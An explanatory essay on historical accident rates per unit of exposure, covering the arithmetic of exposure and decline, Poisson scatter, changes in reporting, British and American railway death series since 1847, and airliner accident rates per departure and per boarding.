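# Historical accident rates per unit of exposure in maturing technologies

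## Accidents, exposure and the rate between them

An accident rate is the number of accidents, or of deaths, divided by the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Statisticians divide railway deaths by the miles passengers travel, airliner crashes by take-offs, and boiler explosions by the number of boilers in use. They do this because a maturing technology usually also spreads, and the yearly number of accidents or deaths can rise just because more trains run or more aircraft fly.

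An accident rate is a fraction with harm as the numerator and activity, called exposure, as the denominator. Suppose a ferry company makes 10,000 crossings in a year and has 2 accidents. Ten years later it makes 40,000 crossings and has 4. Accidents have doubled, but a passenger's risk on each crossing has halved, because the rate has fallen from one accident in 5,000 crossings to one in 10,000.

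Whether the count or the rate matters more depends on the purpose, since the rate describes the danger to someone who has decided to travel and the count describes the burden on everyone. In a study of road safety, the US National Academies defend the rate as the right measure of how well road authorities perform, but they note that hardly anyone would want health policy to aim at fewer deaths per cigarette.

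Both the numerator and the denominator also involve choices. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, divides the number of fatal collisions, derailments and overruns by train-kilometres, excluding pedestrians struck by trains at level crossings. He could instead have counted deaths, or used the British industry's composite of deaths and injuries, in which a major injury counts as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a two-hundredth. The composite is about 50% higher than the count of deaths alone. Some accidents are also hard to classify. In 2001 a car left a motorway at Great Heck and ended up on the railway, causing two trains to collide and killing ten people. Evans classifies this as a collision with a road vehicle, while the industry's risk model groups such events with derailments.

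### When the count falls

Turned round, the definition becomes an identity:

accidents = exposure × accident rate

Koornstra (1992), in *The Evolution of Mobility and Road Safety*, calls the road-traffic version of this tautological, which it is. It becomes useful once one specifies how each factor moves. The simplest assumption is that both change at a steady proportional pace. Let E₀ be the exposure at the start and g its growth rate, and let L₀ be the accident rate at the start and r its decline rate. After t years:

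exposure = E₀ · exp(gt)

accident rate = L₀ · exp(−rt)

accidents per year = E₀ · L₀ · exp((g − r)t)

The yearly number of accidents therefore falls only when r exceeds g. It stays constant when r equals g, and this value of r is the break-even decline. The ferry company's crossings quadrupled in ten years, so g was about 13.9% a year. Its accident rate halved over the same period, so r was about 6.9% a year. Its yearly number of accidents grew at the difference between the two, about 6.9% a year, and so doubled in ten years.

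Road deaths in most rich countries rose until about 1970 and then fell. The Dutch researcher Siem Oppe argued in 1991 that the fall needed no special explanation, since traffic kept rising and the death rate per kilometre kept falling. Brüde and Elvik (2015), in *The turning point in the number of traffic fatalities*, object that these two facts alone do not produce a peak. If traffic grows by 6% every year and the rate falls by 5%, deaths keep rising by about 0.7% a year (1.06 × 0.95 = 1.007). As Koornstra states the condition, deaths peak only if traffic at first grows faster than the rate falls and later grows more slowly. Oppe's model met this condition because he assumed that traffic would level off.

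Norway's peak in deaths was apparently not bound to come when it did. Brüde and Elvik fitted trends to the years up to 1970 and extended them forward. The trends put the peak at 611 deaths in 1985, but the actual peak was 560 deaths in 1970. The Norwegian death rate fell by 2.8% a year before 1970 and by 5.2% a year afterwards. Denmark fits Oppe's account better, since its early trends predicted the peak to within a year. Across six countries, Brüde and Elvik find more support for a real change in the trends. g and r therefore summarise a particular period, and extending them far beyond it requires a reason.

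In a learning curve, the accident rate depends on cumulative exposure, and each doubling of that exposure cuts the rate by the same fraction, set by the learning exponent. Alternatively, safety may improve with time, and Koornstra reports that time-based curves fitted road deaths at least as well.

### Continuous rates and yearly percentages

The rates g and r are continuous, like continuously compounded interest. A decline at rate r lowers the accident rate by a fraction 1 − exp(−r) over a year and halves it in 0.693/r years. Growth at rate g raises exposure by a fraction exp(g) − 1 over a year. These yearly changes are close to r and g when the rates are small, but not when they are large.

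| Continuous rate per year | Growth over one year | Fall over one year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 35 years |
| 5% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 14 years |
| 10% | 10.5% | 9.5% | 6.9 years |
| 20% | 22.1% | 18.1% | 3.5 years |
| 69.3% | 100% | 50% | 1 year |

The last row shows why continuous rates are preferable for the break-even condition. An activity that doubles every year breaks even when its accident rate halves every year. In yearly percentages, the activity grows by 100% while the accident rate falls by 50%, but in continuous terms both rates are 69.3%.

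Published rates of decline are not always labelled as continuous or yearly. Evans estimates that fatal collisions, derailments and overruns per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year in Britain between 1967 and 2019, and his equations show that he means a continuous rate. This is equivalent to a fall of 7.1% over one calendar year, and the rate halves about every nine years. For collisions between trains and road vehicles his figure is 3.8%, which gives a halving time of 18 years. Where a source gives no equations, comparing the accident rates at the start and end of the period can show which kind of decline is meant. In a chapter on European experience in *Rail Safety*, Evans (2022) gives a fall of 5.4% a year from 1990 to 2017 and a rate 77% lower at the end. That matches 27 years of continuous decline at 5.4%, since yearly cuts of 5.4% would give a total fall of 78%.

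British trains ran about 0.45 billion kilometres a year around 1969 and 0.6 billion in 2019, so g was about 0.6% a year. This was far smaller than the 7.4% rate of decline, so the number of fatal accidents fell almost as fast as the accident rate did, from 25 in the five years to 1971 to one in the five years to 2011.

### Why one year is weak evidence

Serious accidents are rare, and rare events come irregularly even when the danger hasn't changed. The standard way to describe this is the Poisson model, which applies to events that occur independently at some average rate. Its only parameter is the expected count, m. The chance of no events is exp(−m), the chance of exactly k events is mᵏ · exp(−m)/k!, and the standard deviation, which measures the usual scatter around the average, is the square root of m.

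If the expected count is 4 accidents a year, about 24% of years will have two or fewer and about 21% will have six or more, even with no change in safety. By this standard, the ferry company's counts of 2 and 4 accidents would prove nothing, so the example works only if those counts are treated as true averages.

Evans bases his railway estimates on a model in which fatal accidents occur at random at a rate of λ (lambda) per billion train-kilometres. The number of deaths in each accident is also random, with a mean of μ (mu), so the expected number of deaths per billion train-kilometres is λμ. For 2019 he estimates λ at 0.289. With 0.603 billion train-kilometres a year, that gives 0.174 fatal accidents a year. At a mean of 3.96 deaths per accident, the expected number of deaths is 0.69 a year.

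No fatal accident occurred in 2019. With 0.174 fatal accidents expected per year, the chance of a year without one is 84%. If the railway were twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 71%, so one such year reveals very little about the risk. *Casualties in railway accidents* (2023, since updated with later figures), from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, lists one serious injury for 2024 and warns against reading a trend into one year when numbers are small.

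Longer runs without a fatal accident can also mislead. The *Annual Health and Safety Report* for 2024/25 from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, describes thirteen years without a fatal train accident, from Grayrigg in 2007 to Carmont in 2020. A passenger died in a collision at Talerddig in October 2024. In June 2026, a driver died when two trains collided at Elstow, the transport secretary told Parliament (Alexander, 2026, in *Bedford train collision*).

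There were no fatal accidents from 2008 to 2019 and three from 2020 to the middle of 2026. Evans's trend implies about three for the first period, and the chance of none is roughly one in twenty. If one extends the trend and holds traffic at its 2019 level, it implies slightly less than one for the second period, and the chance of three or more is about 6%. Each count is unlikely by itself, but the combined total of three is close to the four or so that the trend implies, which suggests that the railway did not become very safe and then dangerous again. The danger may have stopped falling, but these accidents are too few to show it.

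The remedy is to pool many years of data, though the pooled estimate is still uncertain. Evans has 81 accidents over 53 years, and his standard error of 0.9 percentage points on the 7.4% annual decline puts the halving time between about seven and a half and twelve years. Pooling also has a drawback, since old years may not resemble the present. Evans (2003), in *Estimating transport fatality risk from past accident data*, accepts that drawback for trains, where accidents are few, and prefers recent data alone for roads, where they are plentiful. Neither method helps much if a country is small or lucky enough to have very few accidents. When Evans commented on the 2016 figures to PACTS, a British transport-safety charity, Ireland had not had a fatal train accident since 1991, and he described its estimated rate as both very low and very uncertain.

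Another way to deal with the shortage is to model the events that come before accidents, such as trains passing signals at danger. RSSB does this for about 130 kinds of event, relying partly on expert judgement. For 2016 its model gave 2.3 deaths a year in collisions, derailments and overruns, while Evans's method gave 0.9. Both are careful estimates of the same quantity on one of the best-documented railways in the world, yet one is more than twice the other, so a nineteenth-century series that appears exact may be less certain than it looks.

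Death totals vary far more than accident counts. Of the 81 accidents in Evans's data, 37 killed one person each, while the worst three killed 115 of the 321 who died. Deaths in the same accident are not independent events, so a simple Poisson model understates how much the total will vary, as Kegler (2007) points out for injury deaths generally in *Applying the compound Poisson process model to the reporting of injury-related mortality*. On Evans's figures, if one accident is expected in a year, about 4 deaths are expected, with a standard deviation of about 8, whereas a simple Poisson model would give 2. Evans had finished *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways* (2000) when the Ladbroke Grove collision of October 1999 killed about eight times as many people as he would have expected from a whole year of train accidents. He left the original analysis unchanged and added a postscript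 with higher estimates.

### What else can move a recorded count

So far the arithmetic has assumed that every accident enters the record. In practice some do not, and the identity needs another factor, the reporting propensity, which is the chance that an accident which happened is recorded:

recorded accidents = exposure × accident rate × reporting propensity

Apart from chance, the recorded number of accidents can rise because people use the technology more, because each use has become more dangerous, or because people record more of what goes wrong.

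A change in use is the easiest cause to spot if a measure of exposure exists. Railway accidents and deaths in the European Union fell between 2019 and 2021, and EU Reporter's *Rail transport fatalities continued to rise in 2023* notes that passenger traffic dropped sharply in the same years because of the pandemic. Dividing accidents by exposure removes the effect of such changes in traffic. The International Union of Railways found that significant accidents rose after 2020 both in number and per train-kilometre (UIC (2024)), so extra traffic cannot fully explain the rise. The rise could reflect greater danger. It could also reflect fuller reporting, because dividing by exposure doesn't correct for unreported accidents.

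Finnish railway data are an unusually clear example of how reporting affects recorded counts. In early autumn 2024, railway operators were asked, as part of a study, to report every case of trespass they saw. Recorded cases rose from 75 in 2023 to 519 in 2024, while accidents in which trains struck people, which are hard to overlook, rose from 59 to 65. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, attributes the increase in recorded trespass to the reporting and says the true number is probably higher still.

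Old records can undercount accidents. Evans found no fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles away from level crossings in the British reports for 1967 to 1975, although such accidents were recorded every few years afterwards. There may have been none, but he suspects that officials may have recorded the victims as trespassers, and he treats the figure for 1967 to 1971 as unknown instead of zero.

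Changes in reporting also distort the measured decline. If the share of accidents reported grows at a continuous rate p, the recorded accident rate falls at r − p, so a technology can become safer while its recorded rate stays flat. If that share shrinks, the recorded rate can fall even when the technology gets no safer. Death counts are less affected than counts of injuries or near misses, which is one reason long historical series so often use deaths despite their scatter.

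Counts of harm and at least rough measures of use exist for railways, airliners and steam boilers. These are enough to calculate how fast each accident rate fell, whether it fell faster than use grew, and how much the answer changes with the denominator, for instance when journeys replace miles. They are much weaker evidence of why a rate fell, since better equipment, stricter inspection and a shift of traffic to safer routes would all lower it.

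## Railway passenger deaths per journey and per mile

Britain has an unusually long record of railway deaths because the government was collecting returns from the railway companies in the 1840s. The early returns compared deaths with the number of passengers carried, so the series begins as deaths per journey. Converting it to deaths per mile requires an estimate of how far passengers travelled.

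In the first half of 1847, railways in England, Scotland and Ireland carried 23.1 million passengers, of whom 22 died, according to the summary of a return reprinted in *Railway accidents* (2019). The return attributes 14 of these deaths to causes beyond the passengers' control and the other eight to their own folly or lack of caution. This is one death per 1.7 million journeys from causes beyond the passengers' control, and one per 1.05 million when all 22 deaths are counted.

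Twenty years later the statistician William Farr, who had set up the official system for recording causes of death, calculated the risk again. Julian Champkin describes the calculation in a 2013 article for the Royal Statistical Society. The companies had reported 105 passengers killed in 1866–68, or 35 a year, and they carried 250,598,982 passengers in 1867, which gives one death in 7.2 million journeys. The passenger total left out 84,418 season-ticket holders, and after correcting for them Farr put the odds at more than eight million to one. When he priced insurance for commuters, he assumed each made 600 journeys a year. At that rate, season tickets add about 51 million journeys and the risk becomes one in 8.6 million, which is consistent with his figure.

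Farr thought the companies' numbers were too low. Death certificates showed 797 people killed on the railways in 1868, including 24 suicides, while the companies had reported 150 to the Board of Trade, which supervised them. Some companies had no legal duty to report, and Farr suspected that no company counted people who died weeks after an accident. Both totals cover everyone killed, not only passengers. If the companies had missed passenger deaths in the same proportion, the true risk to passengers would have been about five times Farr's figure, but the companies were presumably less likely to miss the death of a passenger than that of a labourer or trespasser.

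For the late nineteenth century, Farnworth, in *Railway Statistics*, reproduces a comparison that J. Holt Schooling published in *The Railway Magazine* in July 1903. One passenger died for every 17.9 million journeys in 1877–81 and one for every 75.6 million in 1897–1901. Journeys rose from 2.9 billion to 5.5 billion between the two five-year periods, so the number of deaths must have fallen from about 162 to about 73. Holt Schooling counted only accidents beyond the passengers' own control. (Farnworth also gives 1,712 million journeys for a single year around 1900. This doesn't fit a five-year total of 5.5 billion, whereas 1,172 million would, so two digits have probably changed places.)

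In 1934 there were 17 deaths in train accidents, or one for every 96 million passengers carried, according to the chief inspecting officer's figures in the Evening Post's *Safe Railways* (1935). The best present-day figure is Evans's estimate of 0.69 deaths a year in 2019, which includes train crew. With about 1.74 billion journeys a year at the end of the 2010s, this is roughly one death per 2.5 billion journeys.

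| Period | Deaths a year | Journeys a year | Journeys per death | Growth rate (g) since the row above | Decline rate (r) since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 1847, doubled | 28 | 46 million | 1.7 million | – | – |
| 1866–68 | 35 | 251 million | 7.2 million | 8.4% | 7.3% |
| 1877–81 | 32 | 580 million | 17.9 million | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 1897–1901 | 15 | 1,100 million | 75.6 million | 3.2% | 7.2% |
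| 1934 | 17 | 1,630 million | 96 million | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| 2019 | 0.69 (estimated) | 1,740 million | 2,500 million | 0.1% | 3.8% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 1847 row counts only the 14 deaths from causes beyond passengers' control, and it is unclear whether Farr's figure of 35 a year is limited in the same way. If his figure includes deaths from passengers' own carelessness, the comparable figure for 1847 is 22, and the first decline rate rises from 7.3% to 9.6%. Only the Victorian figures include Ireland.

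Until about 1880, the risk per journey fell steeply, but the number of journeys grew so fast that deaths stayed roughly level. Growth then slowed while the risk kept falling, and deaths halved. The Tay Bridge disaster of December 1879 distorts this timing because it killed about 75 people, nearly half of the total for 1877–81. Without it, the risk would have fallen by between 4% and 5% a year over the following twenty years, instead of 7.2%. Measuring from Farr's figures directly to 1897–1901 avoids the problem and gives a fall in risk of 7.4% a year, against growth in journeys of 4.6%.

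Progress on this measure then nearly stopped. Train accidents killed about 15 passengers a year around 1900, an average of 18 in 1925–29 and 17 in 1934. Evans's 25 fatal accidents of 1967–71, at about four deaths each, would have killed about 20 people a year, including staff. Meanwhile, annual journeys were falling, from 1,270 million in 1946 to a low of 630 million in 1982. A passenger's risk per journey was therefore probably no lower around 1970 than in 1934. The 3.8% in the last row of the table is an average of several decades of little change and five decades of decline at about 7% a year.

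### From journeys to miles

Farr objected to measuring risk by the journey because the average journey in his day was only 9.6 miles and took perhaps half an hour. He multiplied the tiny risk per journey by the 17,520 half hours in a year and found that a population that never left the train would lose about 2 people in every 1,000 each year to railway accidents. Ordinary mortality at the age of thirty was 10 in 1,000, so sitting in a railway carriage added about a fifth to a thirty-year-old's risk of dying during that time. Farr thought this was too much to neglect.

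At the same average of 9.6 miles per journey, passengers travelled about 2.4 billion miles in 1867, or 2.9 billion including season-ticket holders. This gives an estimated rate of between 12 and 15 deaths per billion passenger-miles. Any error in Farr's distance figure, which is a single national average, would also affect this rate.

Journeys have since become longer. In the year to March 2024, British passengers made 1.61 billion journeys and travelled 60.1 billion kilometres, according to official figures that Farnworth quotes, an average of about 23 miles per journey. If the average was the same in 2019, Evans's estimate equals about 0.017 deaths per billion passenger-miles. Since Farr's time the risk has fallen about 350-fold per journey and, on that assumption, 850-fold per mile. Over 152 years, these are similar annual declines, of 3.9% and 4.4%.

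### Which passenger deaths count

Which deaths are counted makes a bigger difference. In 1934, 17 passengers died in train accidents, or one per 96 million journeys. Another 68 died in accidents connected with the movement of trains but not involving a crash, including 36 who fell from carriages or platforms and 21 who were getting on or off moving trains. Counting all 85 deaths raises the rate to one per 19 million journeys.

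These deaths were usually left out because the victims were considered to blame. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have occurred on Railways* for 1856 attributes 19 of that year's 27 passenger deaths to lack of caution. On two lines, long trains stopped after dark with some carriages short of the station, and passengers who thought they had arrived stepped out and fell from a viaduct. The report attributes these falls mainly to the absence of railings. It also classes twelve railwaymen crushed between buffers or run over while coupling moving wagons as victims of their own misconduct or lack of caution, yet elsewhere it describes the coupling system as defective and a frequent cause of accidents to staff. A rate restricted to causes beyond the victim's control depends on judgements like these, so it can change when officials become more or less willing to blame the victims.

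The British rail regulator, ORR, still makes this distinction. Its *Overview of health and safety performance on Britain's railways in 2014-15* lists three passenger deaths on the main line that year, all from falls at stations and none caused by the industry. No passenger had died in a train accident since 2007. Counting only deaths in train accidents is the right way to judge signals and track, but it omits most of the danger passengers face.

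Official figures for all passenger deaths also show a later improvement. The yearly rates in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary proceedings, average 1.28 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres for 1975–79 and 1.04 for 1985–89, a decline of about 2% a year. In 2022/23 five people other than staff died at mainline stations, including the gap between platform and train, while passengers travelled 53 billion kilometres. That is about 0.09 per billion, less than a tenth of the rate in the late 1980s. The comparison is rough because five deaths is a small number and the networks covered may differ. Hansard also lists 68 passenger deaths in 1987 and 69 in 1988 but gives rates of 1.0 and 1.7, so the rates must leave out some deaths that the totals include.

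### Workers

For most of railway history the people most likely to die were the staff.

| Country and period | Passengers killed | Workers killed | Workers per passenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Ireland, first half of 1847 | 22 | 59 | 2.7 |
| Britain and Ireland, 1856 | 27 | 142 | 5.3 |
| United States, 1902–11 | 4,146 | 33,761 | 8.1 |
| United States, 1923–31 | 747 | 11,469 | 15.4 |
| Great Britain, 1970–79 | 428 | 469 | 1.1 |
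| Great Britain, 1980–89 | 388 | 230 | 0.6 |
| Great Britain, 2000–09, yearly average | 9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| United States, 2000–09, yearly average | 7 | 26 | 3.8 |

The last two rows come from *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013), which attributes the contrast to freight. About 88% of American train-kilometres in 2002–06 were freight, while 89% of British ones were passenger. The earlier American figures come from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal railway regulator, as given in the chapter *Historical Industry and Safety Overview*.

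Workers are exposed to risk by being at work, so their deaths should be divided by employment rather than passenger-miles. The ICC's figures give 2.3 deaths a year per 1,000 employees in 1902–10 and 0.76 in 1923–31, a decline of about 5.4% a year. The chapter credits much of this to federal safety laws, which required automatic couplers and better brakes and limited working hours. British railways in 1856 employed nearly 100,000 people in running the traffic, so 142 deaths is about 1.4 per 1,000. The comparison is rough, since the deaths include contractors' men and Farr later showed how much the companies left out.

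Deaths among railway workers can fall simply because there are fewer workers. *Comparing the Fatality Risks in United States Transportation Across Modes* (Savage, 2013) gives both deaths and hours worked. Between 1975 and 2010, deaths of American railway employees on duty fell from 110 to 20 a year, or by 4.9% a year. Hours worked fell by 2.4% a year and deaths per hour by another 2.4%, so about half of the decline came from a smaller workforce.

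Railway worker deaths in the European Union may have fallen little in recent years. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Progress on safety and interoperability* (2026) reports nearly 30 a year. Evans's rates for 2006–09 imply about 36 a year, but that total includes about five in Britain.

### The reporting change of 1996

The steepest one-year improvement in any of these series never took place. A minister's answer in Hansard (1999) gives British passenger casualties, meaning deaths and injuries together, for accidents involving trains or their movement:

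| Year | Casualties per million passenger-kilometres | Casualties per million journeys |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 0.076 | 1.85 |
| 1993–94 | 0.064 | 1.52 |
| 1995–96 | 0.080 | 1.81 |
| 1996–97 | 0.019 | 0.46 |
| 1998–99 | 0.018 | 0.40 |

Between 1995–96 and 1996–97 the rate per kilometre fell by 76%. Until 1 April 1996, railways had to report every passenger injury. New regulations then required them to report a non-fatal injury only if the passenger went to hospital. If the danger did not change, the share of injuries reported fell to about a quarter of its previous level.

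The recorded casualty rate was slightly higher in 1995–96 than in 1989, fell when the reporting rules changed, and barely moved afterwards. A calculation using only the first and last figures would give a decline of about 16% a year from 1989 to 1998–99, far steeper than any in the long British series. Switching the denominator to journeys would not reveal the error, because casualties per journey fell by almost the same proportion. The warning about the change is in a footnote to the minister's table. Deaths remained reportable throughout, so a series of deaths would not have had this break.

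Death counts also have reporting problems. When someone dies on the track, officials often cannot tell an accident from a suicide. British authorities used to count a death as suicide only after a coroner had ruled it one, and they treated open verdicts as accidents to trespassers. In the 2000s the industry began to classify suspected suicides without waiting for a coroner. Evans reports that accidents to trespassers made up 49% of about 260 trespasser deaths and suicides a year in the 1990s, and about 18% of a similar total in the following decade. Recorded accidental deaths of trespassers therefore fell from roughly 127 to 47 a year, while the total number of deaths barely changed. This problem affects passenger deaths less, which is a good reason to base the long series on them.

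### The United States

American railways were more dangerous than British ones around 1900, but the size of the difference is harder to establish. Holt Schooling found that passengers were nearly eight times as likely to be killed or injured per journey on American railways. He noted that American journeys lasted longer and that the American returns, unlike the British ones, did not record whether accidents were beyond the passengers' control.

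A working paper on steamboats quotes 0.057 passenger deaths per million passenger-miles on American railways in 1900, or 57 per billion. This is probably much too high. The ICC counted 271 passengers killed in 1902, which at that rate would imply about 4.8 billion passenger-miles. American passenger trains ran 363.5 million miles in 1900, so the average train would have carried only 13 people. If it carried 40, a more natural assumption, the rate would be about 19 per billion. The quoted figure may include deaths of people who were not passengers, or its passenger-miles may be wrong.

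Passenger deaths fell quickly in the following decades, from an average of 415 a year in 1902–11 to 83 a year in 1923–31. In 1929, 72 passengers died and railways carried 34.0 billion passenger-miles, a rate of about 2.1 deaths per billion passenger-miles. The rate is approximate because the mileage includes electric railways that may not be in the count of deaths.

Savage has yearly figures for deaths and passenger-miles from 1970, which he averages over eleven years. For the period around 1975, the rate was 1.12 deaths per billion passenger-miles. From 1929 to 1975, the rate fell by about 1.4% a year and passenger-miles fell by 2.7% a year, as Americans moved to cars and aircraft. About two-thirds of the decline in passenger deaths therefore came from people travelling less by train.

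The rate fell to 0.40 in the eleven years around 2005, a decline of 3.4% a year since 1975, while passenger-miles grew by 1.5%. Even eleven years is a short period for events this rare. In 1972, 47 passengers died, compared with 77 in the other ten years from 1970 to 1980 combined. Leaving out 1972 reduces the earlier rate to 0.75 and the decline to 2.1% a year. The moving average falls from 1.01 in 1977 to 0.61 in 1978 because 1972 drops out of the window, even though more passengers died in 1978 than in 1977. Similarly, 58 passengers died in 1993, so the average jumps in 1988, when 1993 enters the window, and halves in 1999, when it leaves.

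Counting non-fatal accidents as well as fatal ones gives far more events and a steadier series. American railways had 9.71 collisions and derailments per million train-miles in 1975 and 2.03 in 2010, a decline of 4.5% a year. With thousands of these accidents a year, chance has little effect on the rate, but the calculated decline still depends on the starting year. The rate rose to a peak of 13.62 in 1978, and from then to 2010 it fell by 5.9% a year.

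### Evans's European estimate

Evans estimates the European trend from all the years of data, which reduces the influence of the first and last. He counts fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre in the 28 countries then in the European Union, plus Norway and Switzerland. PACTS summarises the edition that runs to 2019, in which the rate fell by 5.6% a year from 1990 (95% confidence interval 4.2% to 7.1%). It ended at 0.85 accidents per billion train-kilometres, 78% below its starting point. Given the traffic in 2019, 3.9 fatal accidents and 16 deaths were expected that year, but there were 2 accidents and 9 deaths. In 2016, 6 accidents killed 51 people.

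Traffic growth offset little of this. Dividing Evans's expected accidents by his rates gives about 4.4 billion train-kilometres in 2015 and 4.6 billion in 2019, which is growth of about 1% a year.

The estimated annual decline for Europe has changed little as data have accumulated. It was 6.3% with data to 2009, 5.5% with data to 2015 and 5.4% with data to 2017. Evans's estimate for Britain has changed more, from 5.5% with data to 2003 to 7.4% with data to 2019. He simplified his method in between, but the absence of fatal accidents from 2008 to 2019 must account for much of the difference. Fatal accidents resumed in 2020, so the next British estimate may well be lower. European Union Agency for Railways (2024) extends the European record of fatal collisions and derailments to 2022.

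All these figures describe a small part of railway risk. Evans puts train accidents at about 3% of railway deaths in Europe excluding suicides, and 1% including them. Railway accidents killed 750 people in the European Union in 2024, most of them on the tracks without permission (Higgins, 2025, *Railway deaths in the EU fall in 2024*). The rate of severe accidents at level crossings fell only slowly between 1990 and 2019, and the decline was barely statistically significant. A railway can therefore cut its train accidents by three-quarters in thirty years while its total number of deaths changes much less.

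Evans's explanation of why train accidents became rarer has changed. In the 2020 summary, he found that the mix of causes had not changed over the long term, which suggested that accidents of every kind had become rarer. In the version published in a journal a year later, as described in ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), the share of accidents caused by trains passing signals at danger fell from 40% in 1990–99 to 21% in 2010–19. He attributes this to the spread of train protection systems, which can stop a train when its driver misses a signal.

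The later explanation is plausible, but many of the older accidents have no known cause. In Evans's 2013 data, drivers passing signals at danger caused 35 of the 86 fatal accidents with a known cause in 1990–99 (41%) and 26 of 81 in 2000–10 (32%). Another 40 accidents in the first period and 17 in the second were unexplained. If none of those involved passing a signal at danger, the shares become 28% and 27%, and there was no shift in causes before 2010.

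## Airliner accidents per departure and deaths per boarding

Statisticians usually divide airliner accidents by departures instead of miles, because most of the danger of a flight is around take-off and landing. Take-off, initial climb, final approach and landing take up about 6% of a 90-minute flight but accounted for 70% of fatal accidents in 2016–25, according to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026). Cruising takes up 57% of the flight and accounted for 10% of the fatal accidents.

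A rate per mile can therefore fall just because flights get longer. Since 1959, jets have made 998 million departures and flown 1,969 million hours, an average of just under two hours per flight. In 2025 the average was about 2.4 hours. If one departure in ten million ends in a fatal accident at both averages, and aircraft fly at 500 miles per hour, the average flight lengthens from about 990 miles to 1,180 and the rate falls from 0.101 to 0.085 fatal accidents per billion miles. That is a 17% drop, although the risk per flight has not changed. The rate per hour falls by the same percentage.

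Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation risk at MIT, objects to the rate per 100,000 flight hours that American accident investigators often use. In *How Safe Is It To Fly?*, Barnett (2015) writes that the length of a flight is virtually unrelated to the risk of dying on it. Boeing's figures support him, since a longer flight mainly adds time in cruise, and only 6% of on-board deaths occurred in that phase. The largest share, 31%, occurred in the later part of the climb, after the pilots had retracted the flaps, though nearly half of those deaths come from one accident that killed 157 people.

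Miles are still the right denominator for someone choosing between flying and driving the same distance.

### Jets since 1959

Boeing counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, an average of one per 1.5 million departures, but the rate has changed greatly over that time. Werfelman's *80 Years of Aviation Safety* cites Boeing data showing more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959 and fewer than 5 in 1969. The rate fell at least sevenfold in those ten years, a decline rate of at least 19.5% a year.

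The 1959 rate is a weak starting point because jets made few flights that year. If there were 100,000 departures, for instance, four fatal accidents would have produced a rate of 40 per million. The true danger may have been well above or below the recorded rate, which is why the first year of a new technology is a poor baseline.

Growth in jet flights during that decade is also uncertain. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which covers 1958 to 2025, gives 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 8.3 million in 1975. If growth was steady between those years, there were about 3.3 million in 1969. The yearly number of fatal accidents would then have fallen between 1959 and 1969 only if airlines had made more than about 470,000 jet flights in 1959, which is unlikely because regular transatlantic jet services had begun only the year before. Jet flights probably multiplied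 faster than the accident rate fell, though many of them replaced propeller flights rather than adding to total air travel.

It is harder to say how dangerous those propeller aircraft were. Boeing and Airbus count only jets, Barnett's earliest figures begin in 1960, and Werfelman describes accidents in the early post-war years as frequent but gives no rate. Because none of these series measures scheduled airlines before 1959, the steep early fall may reflect airlines learning to operate a new machine more than a general improvement in flying. Barnett's figures for airlines in rich countries fall more slowly. The risk of dying on a randomly chosen flight was 1 in 400,000 in 1960–69 and 1 in 1 million in 1970–79, a decline of 9.2% a year.

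For recent decades the evidence is much better. Boeing compares 2016–25 with 2006–15:

| Measure | Change between the decades | Continuous yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | +22% | g = 2.0% |
| Fatal accidents per departure | −60% | r = 9.2% |
| All accidents per departure | −35% | r = 4.3% |

The number of fatal accidents roughly halved, to 31 in 2016–25. Boeing's regional figures imply about 285 million departures in that decade, or 0.11 fatal accidents per million. The percentages imply about 63 fatal accidents in 234 million departures in the previous decade. Just over half of all jet departures, but only about 15% of the fatal accidents, have therefore taken place since 2005.

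If fatal accidents follow a Poisson distribution, counts of 63 and 31 are compatible with a fall in the underlying rate of about 38% to 74%. The fall is real, but even ten years of worldwide flying are not enough to tell whether the rate declined by 5% or 13% a year.

The comparison is also easy to misread. Werfelman, using the previous edition, reports a 65% fall in the fatal accident rate "between 1975 and 2024", along with a 23% increase in departures. But jet traffic more than quadrupled between 1975 and 2025, according to Airbus's flight counts, so the percentages must compare the last two decades with each other, as they do in the current edition. A 65% fall is a decline of 10.5% a year if spread over ten years, but only 2.1% a year over 49.

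Airbus gives a fatal accident rate of 0.39 per million flights in 2005 and 0.09 in 2025, a decline of 7.3% a year. The 2025 figure rests on three accidents, and Airbus prefers ten-year averages. These are 0.14 per million for jets with electronic cockpit displays, a generation that dates from 1980, and 0.04 for the later generation with fly-by-wire controls, whose computers can stop a pilot from exceeding safe limits. Fly-by-wire jets made 59% of flights in 2025, so part of the overall decline probably comes from replacing old aircraft. Airbus has a commercial interest in this explanation, since its aircraft make 79% of those flights. Older jets may also fly more often for poorer airlines or carry cargo, in which case part of the gap between generations would come from how and where the jets operate.

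### Deaths per boarding

In Boeing's fatal accident rate, a crash that kills one person counts the same as one that kills three hundred. Barnett instead measures death risk per boarding, the number of passengers killed divided by the number carried. This is the chance that the holder of a randomly chosen boarding pass died on the flight.

Barnett used to favour another measure, death risk per flight, which weights each crash by the share of passengers who die. Suppose one crash kills 28 passengers out of 28 and another kills 28 out of 280. Together they count as two accidents in a fatal accident rate, 56 deaths in death risk per boarding, and 1.1 in death risk per flight, because the first crash scores 1 and the second 0.1. Barnett argued that when a Boeing 737 hits a mountain and everyone dies, the implications for safety are the same whether the aircraft carried 150 passengers or 50.

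Barnett (2018) explains in *Airline Safety* why risk per flight overstates the risk to a passenger. Smaller aircraft were more dangerous in 2008–17, but most passengers travelled on larger ones. The aircraft involved in fatal accidents carried 62 passengers on average, compared with 102 on the average scheduled flight. For rich countries, the risk was 1 in 21.6 million per flight and 1 in 28.8 million per boarding. Barnett now prefers to measure risk per boarding.

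The choice of measure can matter a great deal when crashes are few. Between 1994–96 and 2007–15, the risk on American airlines fell 19-fold per flight and 58-fold per boarding. Death totals are erratic, as on the railways, and Barnett considers them nearly useless for testing whether countries differ. He uses the percentage killed in each crash instead.

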